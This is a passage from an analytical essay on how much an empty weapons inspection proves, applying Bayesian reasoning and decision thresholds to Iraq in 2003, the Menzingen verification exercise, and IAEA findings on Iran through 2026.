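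The result then depends on why the analyst gave 50 percent to a program beyond reach. Iraq's success in hiding its work before 1991 was a reason to take the possibility seriously. So were the intercepted orders to clean up sites, though they turned out to have an innocent explanation. The empty searches cannot be an additional reason, because they are already included in the table's calculation. Kaufmann (2004), in *Threat Inflation and the Failure of the Marketplace of Ideas*, finds similar circular reasoning in the US case for war. He writes that the Bush administration treated Saddam Hussein's hostile intentions as evidence that he had weapons, and the supposed weapons as evidence of his intentions.

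Opinions about Iraq could also affect which reports people believed. Zlotnick recalls that in 1962 Cuban refugees said they had seen objects resembling missiles near Havana. Analysts who thought the Soviet Union would never do anything so foolish were inclined to doubt them. In 2003, by contrast, officials who were sure Iraq had a program may have found it easier to believe defectors who described one.

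The findings of an empty search also go out of date. Zlotnick points out that evidence about a government's current policy loses value with time, because governments change their minds. The IAEA's confidence in December 1998 was therefore worth less by 2002, and even a perfect search in March 2003 would have provided little evidence about 2005.

### Where Washington and Vienna differed

US officials and the IAEA disagreed about both the prior probability that Iraq had a nuclear weapons program and the probability that inspectors would detect one. US officials started from Iraq's record of lying and doubted that inspectors could find what Iraq wanted to hide. The IAEA had more faith in its inspections, and it started from the fact that it had already dismantled Iraq's earlier program.

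The way each side responded to the inspections suggests that their views of the detection probability mattered more than their starting estimates. If Washington had begun 90 percent sure that Iraq had a program and Vienna 30 percent sure, and both thought the winter's inspections had a 90 percent chance of finding one if it existed, Vienna's estimate would have fallen to about 4 percent and Washington's to 47 percent. US officials would have had to admit that their confidence had roughly halved. Powell's reply to ElBaradei on 7 March gave no hint of such a change. But if Washington put the detection probability at only 10 percent, its estimate would have slipped from 90 to 89 percent, which is much closer to what its officials said.

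This reading assumes that the officials believed their own arguments. Kaufmann doubts this, arguing that top officials had already settled on a policy and chose intelligence for its political usefulness. He cites Wolfowitz's remark in May 2003 that weapons of mass destruction were "the one issue that everyone could agree on". If Kaufmann is right, the figures describe a public case and may not match anyone's private estimate.

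In the mid-1970s, the CIA tried a method that would have made the disagreement easier to locate. Schweitzer's *Bayesian Analysis for Intelligence* describes a series of reports on the risk of war between Israel and its neighbors. Each analyst wrote down starting probabilities, then judged how likely each new item of evidence was under each hypothesis. In one worked example, an analyst gives a 10 percent chance that Israel is planning to attack Syria. Israel's finance minister then describes the economy as one of war and scarcity. The analyst thinks this remark 99 percent likely if an attack is coming and 80 percent likely if not, so the estimate rises only to 12 percent. An official using this method for Iraq would have had to state how likely 237 fruitless inspections were if Iraq had a program, and others could have challenged the number.

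Before inspectors returned to Iraq, ElBaradei told reporters that inspections could not give 100 percent certainty but that "even a 90% level of assurance" was better than having nobody there, according to the IAEA's *DGs Press Briefing at the General Conference*. He did not say what the 90 percent measured. If he meant the chance of detecting a program, a listener who was 90 percent sure beforehand that Iraq had one should still have put the chance at 47 percent after a search that found nothing. To become 90 percent sure that Iraq had no program, that listener would have needed inspections with a nearly 99 percent chance of detecting one.

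How much an empty search proves also depends on what counts as a program. Suppose an analyst gives a 20 percent chance to an enrichment effort and a further 10 percent to a small team working only on bomb design. If inspections had a 95 percent chance of finding the first and a 30 percent chance of finding the second, an empty search would lower the chance of enrichment to about 1 percent and the chance of a design team to about 9 percent. These numbers are also invented, but they match the position of the IAEA, which was fairly confident about enrichment and undecided about weaponization.

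### A test at one site

Organizers can plant something at a single site to see whether inspectors find it, but nobody can hide a practice weapons program in a country to test a wider search. *Menzingen Verification Experiment* (Podvig 2023) reports on an exercise of this kind that the UN Institute for Disarmament Research held on 8 March 2023 at a disused air defense base near Menzingen, Switzerland. The scenario was a treaty under which states remove nuclear weapons from storage sites near the aircraft and missiles that would carry them. Six people played the inspectors and six played the hosts.

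The base measured about 600 by 400 meters and had 32 hardened bunkers. The hosts supplied a map that marked each building as either a possible weapons store, which inspectors could choose to enter, or an auxiliary building, which they could enter only with permission. In little more than an hour of walking, the inspectors found several structures missing from the map. One was a bunker that looked identical to the declared ones. The hosts said it belonged to the launch control system and refused to open it. Podvig concluded that inspectors should have the right to enter every building inside the perimeter, since otherwise the search depends on how the hosts label the buildings.

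*Ceci N'est Pas Une Bombe*, by Lepowsky, Kreutle and colleagues, also discusses four bunkers that the organizers had prepared for radiation measurements. Each bunker held a container. One container held a neutron source, one held depleted uranium, and two were empty. The inspectors did not know which were which.

| Container | Reading | Alarm threshold | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutron source | 4,485 neutron counts | 28 | Detected |
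| Empty, next door to the neutron source | 45 neutron counts | 28 | False alarm |
| Depleted uranium | 1,744 gamma counts | 52 | Detected |
| Empty | 130 gamma counts in the plutonium range | 146 | Absence confirmed |

The inspectors measured the natural neutron background outdoors because they could not move the containers out of the bunkers. They counted 13 neutrons in 150 seconds and set the alarm threshold at that number plus four times its square root. The false alarm probably came from neutrons leaking through from the bunker next door. After the organizers removed the sources, the same spot gave only 1.5 counts. The other empty container also nearly set off an alarm. The inspectors reported that they could not confirm the absence of weapons at the site, although there were none.

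False alarms change the formula. If F is the chance of an alarm when there is no program, the probability that a program exists after a clean result becomes P(1−D) / (P(1−D) + (1−P)(1−F)). With P at 50 percent, D at 90 percent and F at 50 percent, that probability is about 17 percent, compared with 9 percent without false alarms. The bigger problem is that half of all honest hosts would not get a clean result.

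Menzingen gives little idea of the detection probability, because two successes in two attempts are compatible with a method that often fails. The sources also had almost no shielding and were in containers that the inspectors were going to measure anyway. The measurement team described how a host could cheat by hiding a radiation source nearby while inspectors measured the background, then taking it away. A false background of 4,300 counts would have raised the threshold to about 4,560, enough to hide the neutron source, though inspectors would surely have questioned so high a figure.

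The hosts could also have moved real weapons out before the inspectors arrived, because the rules gave them at least 24 hours' warning. The organizers tried to watch the base with commercial satellites during that period, but only two of the six companies they approached could supply suitable images, and cloud blocked the view on the days before the inspection. A radar satellite picked up what may have been a vehicle leaving. Most inspections in Iraq came without warning, which was an advantage over Menzingen.

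Even so, the Menzingen inspectors had a far easier task than the IAEA. Their treaty covered a short list of known storage sites, and it relied on states' practice of keeping nuclear weapons in guarded, purpose-built places that satellites can recognize. Podvig calls it a "very difficult problem" to confirm that a whole country has no nuclear weapons, because inspectors would need access to virtually any facility. A weapons program is even harder to rule out, because it may not yet have produced a weapon to store.

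The inspected state can improve the odds by taking on more of the verification itself. *Projects on Nuclear Disarmament Verification* describes a 2025 proposal by Tamara Patton and Podvig for "demonstrative verification", in which a state tries to prove its own compliance to an international audience. The state would follow a detailed protocol and rely on open data instead of intelligence, possibly with independent observers.

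Podvig's account of inspections also gives Washington some support. He writes that inspections rarely if ever uncover a violation directly, and that a state's unwillingness to cooperate has been the most reliable sign of one. But a state with no nuclear program may also fail to cooperate fully, as Iraq did in 2003.

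## How much doubt is acceptable and who decides

A government can use Bayes' theorem to work out how likely a weapons program still is after a search finds nothing, but it must decide for itself whether that likelihood is low enough to accept. In its October 1997 report on Iraq, quoted by the Iraq Inquiry, the IAEA said that some uncertainty was inevitable and wrote, "The extent to which such uncertainty is acceptable is a policy judgement."

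In a briefing a month later, attached to Annan's *Letter dated 3 December 1997 from the Secretary-General* (1997), the leader of the agency's Iraq team went further and told the Security Council that the judgement was "not a technical one". The agency's role, the team leader said, was to report the facts, and the Council's was to decide whether to interpret them favourably.

Inspectors report what they found and how confident they are, and governments decide what to do about it. This division makes sense because an engineer who can tell whether a magnet fits a centrifuge has no special knowledge of what the consequences of a war would be.

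In practice, the line between assessing evidence and making policy was blurry. In 2003, ElBaradei told the Council whether the agency could yet offer credible assurance, without giving a probability. To do that, the agency first had to decide how much evidence was enough. ElBaradei also made a policy judgment about the value of waiting. On 27 January, according to UN News, he said the extra months of inspection would be "a valuable investment in peace" because they could help avoid a war.

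The 1997 briefing made clear that the Security Council was to decide, but in 2003 it was split. The Acronym Institute observed that each of the five permanent members could read the inspectors' reports as supporting its own position.

### When to act on a probability

The simplest decision rule compares the loss from acting with the expected loss from doing nothing. Let p be the probability that a country has a nuclear weapons program, L the loss a government would suffer if it left a real program alone, and C the loss it would suffer from a war to remove one. The government should act if p × L is greater than C, so its threshold for p is C/L. The rule assumes that the war would work and that C would be the same whether or not there was a program.

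Suppose Washington and Paris agree that there is a 20 percent chance that Iraq has a nuclear weapons program. In arbitrary units, Washington puts the harm from leaving a real program alone at 100 and the harm from war at 10, so its threshold for attacking is 10 percent and it should attack. Paris puts the same harms at 50 and 20, so its threshold is 40 percent and it should not. They could share all their intelligence and still disagree, because they weigh the harms differently.

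Before the Iraq war, governments differed roughly in whether they emphasized the risks of war or of inaction. Dominique de Villepin, the French foreign minister, told the UN Security Council on 7 March 2003 that a war would increase terrorism and risk more instability in the Middle East, according to the United Nations summary. The 2002 US National Security Strategy, as quoted in Brookings (2016), said that "the greater the threat, the greater is the risk of inaction", and that the case for acting first could be compelling "even if uncertainty remains as to the time" of an attack. That uncertainty is about when an enemy will strike. In Iraq's case, governments were also unsure whether the weapons existed, which is a much bigger doubt.

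A more extreme version is the "one percent doctrine" attributed to Vice President Dick Cheney, under which the United States should treat unlikely but catastrophic events as if they were certain. Weighing harms by their probability does justify acting on a 1 percent chance if the catastrophe would be more than 100 times as harmful as acting. But a government that treats that chance as a certainty would go to war even if the catastrophe would be only slightly more harmful than the war.

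In the Hoover Institution's *Absent Weapons Don't Imply Faulty Intelligence* (2003), the economist Charles Wolf defended the invasion by distinguishing the error of assuming that Iraq had banned weapons when it didn't from the error of assuming that it had none when it did. Wolf wrote that the Bush administration considered the second error too grave to risk, and that the public pays the president to make this sort of judgment. He pointed out that if the odds that Iraq had such weapons were five to one, finding none would hardly discredit the estimate.

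He was right that one bad outcome does not prove that a decision was unreasonable. But a government can eliminate the risk of missing a weapons program only by attacking every state it suspects, so it still has to say how many mistaken wars it would accept. Leaving the choice to one president is also a problem, because each government tends to count mainly its own losses, and much of the harm from a war in Iraq would fall on Iraqis and their neighbors. A threshold that ignores that harm is too low, which is a reason to have a wider group of states decide. The wider group is biased too, since some of its members may have little to lose from an Iraqi bomb.

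### What more inspection was worth

Governments could also wait and let the inspectors continue. The table gives the average loss from each choice, using the same invented figures. After an inspection, each government acts if the remaining probability is above its threshold.

| Choice | Washington | Paris |
|---|---|---|
| Attack now | 10 | 20 |
| Do nothing | 20 | 10 |
| Inspect first, with an 80% detection probability | 5.6 | 5.2 |
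| Inspect first, with a 30% detection probability | 10 | 8.2 |

With the better inspections, there is a 16 percent chance that inspectors find a program and Washington goes to war, a loss of 10. There is a 4 percent chance that they miss one, a loss of 100. Washington's average loss is therefore 5.6, compared with 10 for attacking now, so it should wait unless the delay itself would add a loss of more than 4.4.

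The weaker inspections are no use to Washington because it will attack whatever the inspectors report. If they find no program, the probability falls only from 20 to about 15 percent, which is still above Washington's threshold. With these figures, the detection probability has to exceed about 56 percent before finding nothing would change Washington's mind. Even the weaker inspections are useful to Paris, which is inclined to do nothing but would change its mind if they found a program. The two governments could therefore disagree about giving inspectors more time even if they agreed about how likely a program was and how good the inspectors were.

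The IAEA wanted another two to three months from 17 March, and it still had a lot to learn. On 14 February, ElBaradei had told the Council that inspections had only just moved from a "reconnaissance phase" to an "investigative phase", according to the IAEA text. Iraqis had recently started to accept private interviews, and the agency was still analyzing the trading companies' files.

Since Iraq had no nuclear program, the most likely result was credible assurance of that by June. This would not have settled the questions about chemical and biological weapons, for which Blix also needed months. But a nuclear weapon was the worst of the possible threats. Once a government had nearly ruled it out, the loss it was trying to prevent would be much smaller, so its threshold for war should rise.

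The United States and Britain mainly argued that waiting would achieve nothing. Powell told the Council on 7 March that the issue was whether Iraq had chosen to cooperate, and that neither more inspectors nor more time would resolve it. Jack Straw said that Iraq might need time to invent more falsehoods but "the truth took only seconds to tell", and that it "defied all experience" to expect open-ended inspections to disarm Iraq without its full cooperation.

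They also thought delay was risky. Powell said Iraq was playing for time to divide the international community. Both ministers believed that Iraq had made its recent concessions only because an army was waiting nearby, so any sign of hesitation might have ended the concessions. The army could not wait indefinitely. In mid-January, Arab News' *Inspectors need a few months more in Iraq* (2003) reported that inspectors wanted up to a year, while US forces would be ready to fight within weeks.

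The argument about pressure is good, but it supports keeping the troops in place as much as using them. Igor Ivanov, the Russian foreign minister, also partly credited the military build-up for Iraq's progress, and concluded that inspections should continue.

The proposed timetables were fairly close. The United States, Britain and Spain wanted to give Iraq until 17 March. De Villepin proposed a ranked list of disarmament tasks, a progress report every three weeks and an assessment after 120 days, or sooner if the inspectors thought it feasible. On 13 March, in an interview carried by Fox News (2015), ElBaradei suggested staggered deadlines with no ultimatum and offered to return to Baghdad to help. But France had not agreed to a war after the 120 days, so a later deadline would not have resolved the dispute if Iraq had missed it.

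### Attacking a state that has no program

Debs and Monteiro (2014) argue in *Known Unknowns* that a strong state can rationally attack on inconclusive evidence. In their model, a weaker state decides whether to make a costly investment in weapons that will eventually shift the balance of power. The stronger state can attack before that shift happens.

If the stronger state could see everything, there would be no war, because the weaker state would know that any attempt to arm would bring an attack and so would not try. But if the weaker state might escape notice, it may be tempted to arm in secret and present the weapon as a fait accompli. The stronger state knows this, so a lack of evidence does little to reassure it, and it may attack just in case. War becomes more likely as the stronger state's information gets worse, and as the feared shift in power grows relative to the cost of fighting.

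They find, surprisingly, that the more effective preventive wars are, the more likely a strong state is to launch them against states that are not arming. The threshold rule partly explains this. If a war would do the attacker little harm and is sure to work, the threshold is low, and a government that attacks when there is a 10 percent chance that the target is arming will be wrong nine times out of ten. The threat of such a war also deters many states from arming, so a larger share of the states still under suspicion are innocent.

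Debs and Monteiro (2013), in *What Caused the Iraq War?*, apply this to the invasion. They say the attacks of 11 September 2001 made US leaders less confident of spotting a threat in time and more worried about the consequences of an Iraqi bomb. The Gulf War had suggested that Iraq would be easy to defeat. North Korea did have a nuclear weapons program, but it could have inflicted terrible damage on the United States and its allies with conventional weapons. A North Korean bomb would also have changed less, since Washington already had few military options there.

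David Lake, another political scientist, made three objections in a reply on the blog Duck of Minerva. First, he argued that Saddam Hussein hadn't really tried to prove he was disarmed. Lake agreed that it is hard to prove a negative, but thought Saddam had deliberately kept Iran and his own population guessing. Helfont rejects that explanation on the basis of Iraqi records. Second, Lake argued that the model applies only if the attacker is uncertain, whereas everyone in the Bush administration was "absolutely convinced" that Iraq was developing banned weapons. Third, he argued that the administration had defined success as removing Saddam and ignored the burden of governing Iraq afterwards.

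Debs and Monteiro replied that misperceptions and Saddam's multiple audiences contributed to the war, but that it could have happened without them. They argued that US officials were not certain Iraq was arming, but could not rule it out and could not be sure of catching a later attempt in time. They accepted that the administration had demanded an exceptionally high standard of evidence that Iraq had no weapons. They also stressed that they were explaining the war, not justifying it, and noted that the conditions that made it attractive also made it more likely to be a mistake.

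Their answer on certainty is plausible for the future, since an official who was sure about Iraq's present program could still worry about detecting the next one. It fits less well with what officials said publicly about the present. Their answer on costs is weaker, and costs were probably Lake's best point. If war would cost Washington 40 in the earlier example, its threshold would be 40 percent, and it should not attack at 20 percent. A commenter on Lake's post, drawing on the book *Leaders at War*, suggested that Al Gore might have stayed out of Iraq for this reason. Gore thought any intervention would have to include rebuilding the country, so he would have counted that cost from the start.

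Another reader objected that inspections had failed to settle the matter only because the invasion stopped them. This is a fair criticism of any account that treats the US government's uncertainty as fixed. That uncertainty was shrinking in March 2003, at least about a nuclear program, and Washington chose to invade before it shrank further.

### Whether the standard should vary

After the war, a US Senate committee blamed bad intelligence. Levi (2004), in *Uncertainty and WMD*, an essay for the Brookings Institution, replied that even perfect intelligence work would not have made the decision obvious. Iraqis' denials that there were weapons were weak evidence, because an Iraqi ran no special risk by making one, whether or not it was true. Some people nevertheless thought the CIA should have believed them. Levi asked whether 100 similar denials from inside Iran would change anyone's mind.

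Levi thought governments should instead debate how to act under uncertainty, including whether a suspect state should have to prove its innocence, whether others should assume that a state which obstructs inspectors is hiding weapons, and whether the standard of proof should be the same for every state. He left these questions open. He wrote that Americans had begun to discuss them in the summer of 2002, but that the discussion faded in September, when the president and other officials started to speak about Iraq's weapons with more certainty.

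The threshold rule supports varying the standard with the harm. People evacuate a building on a much weaker suspicion of a bomb than of a burst pipe. Waxman's *The Use of Force Against States that Might Have Weapons* (2009) argues that rules of evidence reflect policy choices about how to balance risks. He expects the hardest future crises to involve intelligence that reasonable people can dispute and nobody can resolve with high certainty. If he is right, a uniform demand for near-certainty would rule out action in those crises.

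A state's record also seems relevant. ElBaradei linked the Council's demand for a high degree of assurance to Iraq's record, according to UN News' *IAEA chief sees no proof of illegal nuclear activity*. Putting the burden of proof on a state that has cheated also gives other states a reason not to cheat.

A state's record of deception already raises the prior probability that it has a program, and it may lower the estimated chance that inspectors would detect one. A government that accounts for both and then demands a higher standard of proof because of that record is counting the same lies twice. The standard of proof should reflect how much harm a bomb would do, since that has no bearing on whether one exists.

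If the acceptable level of doubt depends on the potential harm, governments can exaggerate that harm. If the imagined loss is large enough, any probability above zero will justify a war, and no inspection can prevent it. A standard that varies with how damaging a war would be is also harshest for weak states, as the contrast between Iraq and North Korea shows, and gives them a reason to acquire weapons that would make an attack more damaging to the attacker. A state that expects to fail no matter what it discloses has little reason to disclose anything.

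International law does not settle how much doubt is acceptable. *Fluctuating Evidentiary Standards for Self-Defence in the International Court of Justice* finds that an implicit standard of evidence was emerging from the court's cases on Nicaragua and on Iranian oil platforms, but that its later judgment on Congo and Uganda made the standard unclear again.

The most defensible arrangement is probably to let the acceptable level of doubt depend on the harm, and to let other governments challenge one government's estimate of that harm if they do not share its fears.

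### Monitoring as insurance

More inspection would have lowered the probability that Iraq had an undetected program. Ongoing monitoring and verification would have made it less dangerous for inspectors to miss one, because monitors might still have caught it before it produced a bomb.

In the earlier example, Washington would lose 100 by leaving a real program alone. Suppose monitors had a 70 percent chance of catching the program in time, and Washington would then lose only 10 by going to war. The average loss from leaving a real program alone falls to 37, and the probability of a program needed to justify an attack rises from 10 to 27 percent. If Washington thinks the probability is 20 percent, it no longer has a reason to attack, even though it has learned nothing new about Iraq.

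After seven years of inspections in Iraq, ElBaradei described the monitoring system in an article for the IAEA. Monitors checked that Iraq was not misusing its known factories and equipment, and they searched the whole country for signs of banned work. The agency designed the system on the assumption that Iraq already knew how to design and build a nuclear weapon. Monitoring would continue after the Security Council lifted the oil embargo, until the Council decided otherwise.

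By late 1997 the agency was putting most of its Iraq resources into monitoring. It still wanted answers about the old program, partly because knowing how far Iraq had got would help it decide what to watch. In March 2003 ElBaradei planned to put 24-hour cameras on every machine that might be able to make centrifuge tubes, and to back them up with unannounced inspections. Blix told the Council that monitoring would continue after disarmament to "strike an alarm" if a program revived.

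The IAEA acknowledged that Iraq could get around much of the monitoring system by buying weapon-usable material abroad, since it would then have no enrichment plant for monitors to detect. A small design team would also be hard to spot, so there might be little warning.

Monitoring also required Iraq to keep letting inspectors in, and the Security Council to respond if it stopped. This arrangement had failed once before, when Iraq stopped cooperating in 1998 and monitoring lapsed for almost four years.

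## How inspectors and intelligence agencies word a finding of absence

Governments rely on a few sentences in an inspectors' report or an intelligence estimate to judge how much doubt remains. Inspectors usually describe their search and leave readers to judge what it implies, while intelligence agencies usually state a conclusion and their confidence in it. Readers often take both kinds of statement to mean more, or less, than the writers intended.

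### From "cannot verify" to "was not in the main building"

The phrases in this table run roughly from weakest to strongest.

| Wording | What it claims | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| "cannot verify" (Iran, 2026) | Nothing about whether the thing exists | Only a record of the missing access |
| "has not received additional information" (Iran, 2015) | Nobody has supplied anything new | A record of what arrived, but no search |
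| "no evidence" (Iraq, January 2003) | A search found nothing | A search, good or bad |
| "no credible indications" (Iran, 2015) | There were no leads, or none that the agency believes | A search and an assessment of the leads |
| "consistent with the amounts declared" (South Africa, 1993) | Records agree with the state's account | Records that could have contradicted the account |
| "all nuclear material remained in peaceful activities" (75 states, 2024) | The state has neither diverted nor hidden any material | Wide access, and a judgment that the search was good enough |
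| "was not in the main building" (a steel cylinder in Iran, 2015) | One object was absent from one place on one day | Somebody looked around the whole place |

Like ElBaradei's "plausible indication", "no credible indications" is a stronger claim than "no evidence", but it still allows for indications that the agency did not believe.

The claim about the cylinder is the strongest because it is so narrow. Inspectors cannot see all of a country the way visitors can see all of a room.

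The order is based only on the wording of each finding. A report of "no evidence" after a thorough search can still be more informative than a confident conclusion after a poor one.

### The two annual conclusions

Each year the IAEA publishes a Safeguards Statement with its conclusions about the states it inspects. The narrower conclusion is that *declared* nuclear material remained in peaceful activities. Inspectors can reach it by checking a state's accounts, seals and cameras against its declaration. The broader conclusion is that *all* nuclear material remained in peaceful activities, which also requires the declaration to be complete. The agency can draw it only for a state that has brought into force an additional protocol, an agreement that gives inspectors more information and access to more places.

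The broader conclusion is the agency's strongest routine statement about a country. To draw it, the agency must find no indication that the state has diverted declared material. It must also find "no indications of undeclared nuclear material and activities", as the IAEA (2025) put it in a report on Iran. The agency draws the conclusion from these two findings once it judges that it has had enough access that it would probably have seen signs of anything hidden. In March 2003 it had not yet made that judgment about Iraq.

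For 2025 the agency drew the broader conclusion for 75 states, according to the European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026). It was still evaluating another 63 that had an additional protocol in force. The IAEA gave a fuller breakdown for 2024, when it applied safeguards in 190 states:

| Conclusion for 2024 | States |
|---|---|
| All nuclear material remained in peaceful activities | 75 |
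| Declared material did; additional protocol in force, evaluation continuing | 61 |
| Declared material did; no additional protocol | 31 |
| Narrower conclusions for the five recognized nuclear powers, India, Israel and Pakistan | 8 |
| No conclusion | 15 |

Nuclear Engineering International reported that the 15 states in the last row had outdated versions of an agreement meant for countries with little or no nuclear material. The old text suspends a state's duty to send the agency an initial report on all its nuclear material. Without that report, inspectors have no declaration to check. These states probably have no weapons programs, but the agency would be guessing if it told its members so.

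The search behind a broader conclusion can be much less intensive than the one in Iraq. According to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026), the agency conducted nearly 3,000 verifications in 191 states in 2025. That is about 16 per state on average, though a country with a large nuclear industry needs far more than one with a single research reactor. Inspectors carried out 237 inspections in Iraq in under four months and still did not offer credible assurance. One reason for the difference is that a secret program is much less likely to begin with in a state that has little equipment and has never hidden anything.

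A state can also fail to receive the broader conclusion without being under suspicion. The agency could not draw it for Ukraine for 2025 because Russia's war prevented inspectors from verifying some of the material Ukraine had declared, but the agency found no indications there that raised a proliferation concern.

Both conclusions are about nuclear material, so a team designing a bomb on computers, without any uranium, would not make either one false. The agency would still want to know about such work, which was the kind inspectors had found hardest to rule out in Iraq.

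The wording can also have legal effects. In the resolution endorsing the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, the Security Council asked the agency's head to report as soon as the agency reached the broader conclusion for Iran (reproduced in James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, 2026). Under the deal, that report could have ended some sanctions earlier, but the agency never reached the conclusion.

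### Iran in 2015

Under the 2015 deal, Iran accepted limits on its nuclear program in return for relief from sanctions. It also agreed to answer the IAEA's old questions about weapons work by the end of that year. Yukiya Amano, then head of the agency, warned that the result would not be a "yes or no" answer, according to Xinhua's *No credible evidence on Iran's atomic bomb plan after 2009* (2015).

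The IAEA's *Final Assessment on Past and Present Outstanding Issues regarding Iran’s Nuclear Programme* (2015) divided the evidence into 12 areas, and its wording changed with the evidence in each:

- On computer modeling of a nuclear explosive, the agency made a positive finding. It assessed that Iran had done such work before 2004 and again between 2005 and 2009, though the calculations were incomplete.
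- On nuclear material, it had "not found indications" of an undeclared fuel cycle beyond what Iran had later admitted. It added that any material available to the weapons effort would have been "within the uncertainties" of its measurements.
- On suspicious purchases, it had no information about any attempts after 2007.
- On the system for arming and firing a warhead, it had received nothing new since 2011.

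The finding on nuclear material is useful because it includes a rough detection limit. In 2011 inspectors noticed that several kilograms of natural uranium might be missing from a laboratory's records. The agency later decided its measurements were not precise enough to tell whether any was. Inspectors might therefore overlook a few kilograms of natural uranium, which is far too little for a bomb.

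The most disputed site was Parchin, a military complex where Iran had reportedly installed a large steel cylinder in 2000 to contain explosive tests. The agency asked for access in February 2012. Over the next few years, satellite images showed Iran demolishing five structures, scraping the ground and refurbishing the main building. When Amano went inside in September 2015, the cylinder was not there. The agency reported the cylinder's absence as a fact, but also wrote that Iran's activities had "seriously undermined" its ability to verify what had happened at the site.

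Iran claimed that the building had always stored chemicals for making explosives. The agency found no trace of them in its samples and counted this against Iran's account. This was reasonable, because chemicals stored for years would normally leave traces. But the refurbishment could have removed those traces too, which weakens the evidence.

The IAEA assessed that Iran had run a coordinated effort before the end of 2003 and had done some further work later. It also assessed that none of this went beyond feasibility and scientific studies and acquiring some relevant skills. The agency wrote that it had "no credible indications" of work relevant to a nuclear explosive after 2009.

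The word "credible" matters here because the agency could have had reports about the period after 2009 and still written the sentence truthfully. One government had told the agency that in about 2006 Iran began a four-year project on a neutron source that could start a nuclear explosion. That project would have run until about 2010. By 2015 the agency had decided that one of its indicators for such work was weaker than it had thought.

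Some accounts of the finding left out its date. *IAEA Releases Report on PMD in Iran's Nuclear Program*, from Iran's Tasnim News Agency, opened by saying that the IAEA had no credible indications of suspicious work in Iran's nuclear activities. It did not quote the assessment that a coordinated weapons effort had existed until further down. The IAEA's board closed the investigation that month. UN News' *UN ends probe into Iran's past nuclear activities* reports that Amano told the board the IAEA could not reconstruct every detail but could clarify enough to assess the whole picture.

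The case reopened in 2019, when the IAEA began asking about possible undeclared material, a year after Israel published documents it had taken from an Iranian archive. The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), a full assessment requested by the agency's board, found that three undeclared locations had belonged to a structured nuclear program that lasted until the early 2000s. This added to what the agency had known about the period before 2004 but did not contradict the sentence about the years after 2009. That sentence was harder to overturn because its scope was narrower.

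### "No proof" and "no assurance" in June 2025

According to the IAEA, Rafael Grossi, Amano's successor, told the board in June 2025 that the agency would not be "in a position to provide assurance" that Iran's program was exclusively peaceful until Iran helped resolve the open questions. He also said the agency could not ignore Iran's stockpile of more than 400 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. On 12 June the board found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement. Israel attacked Iran the next day, and on 22 June the United States bombed three nuclear sites.

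Between those attacks, Grossi told CNN that the agency had no proof of "a systematic effort" by Iran to build a nuclear weapon, according to *IAEA Chief Says There’s ‘No Proof’ Iran Working Toward a Nuclear Bomb*. This was compatible with what he had told the board, though many people heard it as a retreat. Iran had not explained old traces of uranium and was enriching to a level with little civilian use, so the agency could not call the program exclusively peaceful. It also had no proof that Iran was currently building a bomb, and a country can be in that position for years.

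Each side could therefore quote the statement that helped it. ThePrint's *‘No proof of effort by Iran to move toward nuclear weapon’* reported that Iran's embassy in India circulated the "no proof" remark. According to Okaz, Iran's foreign ministry spokesman, Esmaeil Baghaei, used the remark to accuse Grossi of concealing the truth in the earlier report, which Baghaei said Israel had then used as a pretext for its attack. Grossi replied that military action was a political decision unrelated to the agency's reports.

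Headline writers changed the meaning further. On 18 June Grossi told Sky News that the agency "could not affirm" any systematic effort to make a nuclear weapon. The phrase is ambiguous, since a person who cannot affirm something may doubt it or may not know. Ukrainian News' headline, *IAEA does not believe Iran was trying to build nuclear weapons*, presented it as a belief that there was no such effort.

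### Iran after the inspectors lost access

Inspectors left Iran by the end of June 2025. Newsday reported in February 2026 that they had since visited every undamaged site at least once, except an unfinished power plant. Iran did not let them into the bombed sites. The United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February 2026, and the agency stopped its work in the country. Since then it has inspected only the nuclear power plant at Bushehr.

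In June 2026, the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) listed what the agency "cannot verify", including the size of Iran's uranium stockpile, its inventory of centrifuges, and whether it had suspended enrichment. The agency estimated that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to as much as 60 percent when the first attacks began, of which it had verified 432.9 kilograms. It could give no information about the uranium's current location. It also could not give "credible assurance" about the absence of undeclared material and activities until Iran resumed applying its additional protocol, which it had stopped doing in February 2021.

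That document mainly covered declared facilities. The Institute for Science and International Security (2026) complained that the document did not address suspected weapons-related sites that the United States and Israel had bombed. If an agency's report omits a site, readers may wrongly assume that the agency looked there and found nothing.

Both sides used the missing access as an argument. In September the Western powers justified reporting Iran to the Security Council by quoting the agency's judgment that its lack of information and access was "a matter of proliferation concern" (UK government, *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran*, 2026). The board agreed to report Iran by 23 votes to 3, with eight abstentions (Arms Control Association, *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council*, 2026). Kazem Gharibabadi, Iran's deputy foreign minister, replied that the same countries had attacked the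 sites, disrupted verification and then used "that very disruption as a pretext" (quoted in The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

Both arguments have some force. The attacks caused the first interruption, and Iran could reasonably fear more. But Murphy (2026), in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, reported that in November the four Western powers cited Grossi's view that no technical reason now prevented inspectors from reaching the sites. Whoever is to blame, a finding of "cannot verify" is not evidence about what Iran has done with the uranium.

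On 27 October Grossi told the Security Council that the agency had "not identified any activity to repair or reconstruct" the damaged facilities. The Free Press Journal's headline, *Iran Has Not Rebuilt Nuclear Sites Hit By US-Israel Strikes* (2026), turned this into a claim that no rebuilding had happened. Inspectors are shut out of those sites, so the agency has had to rely heavily on satellite images, which can show new roofs and cleared roads but not work in a tunnel. Grossi's statement also covered only damaged facilities. The Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026) reports that Iran has declared another enrichment plant at Isfahan that inspectors have never seen, and that the agency "does not know" its exact location or whether it contains nuclear material.

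Iran's case also shows how quickly a finding can become outdated. Under the agency's guidelines, inspectors should normally verify highly enriched uranium every month. By November 2026, they had not done so in Iran for about 17 months. Journalists still write that Iran has 440.9 kilograms, but that figure is the agency's estimate for 13 June 2025.

### Confidence levels and the 2007 US estimate

In *Iran: Nuclear Intentions and Capabilities* (2007), the US National Intelligence Council, which writes joint assessments for the American intelligence agencies, judged "with high confidence" that Iran had halted its nuclear weapons program in the fall of 2003. It had only moderate confidence that Iran had not restarted the program by mid-2007. It also had moderate-to-high confidence that Iran was at least keeping the option open.

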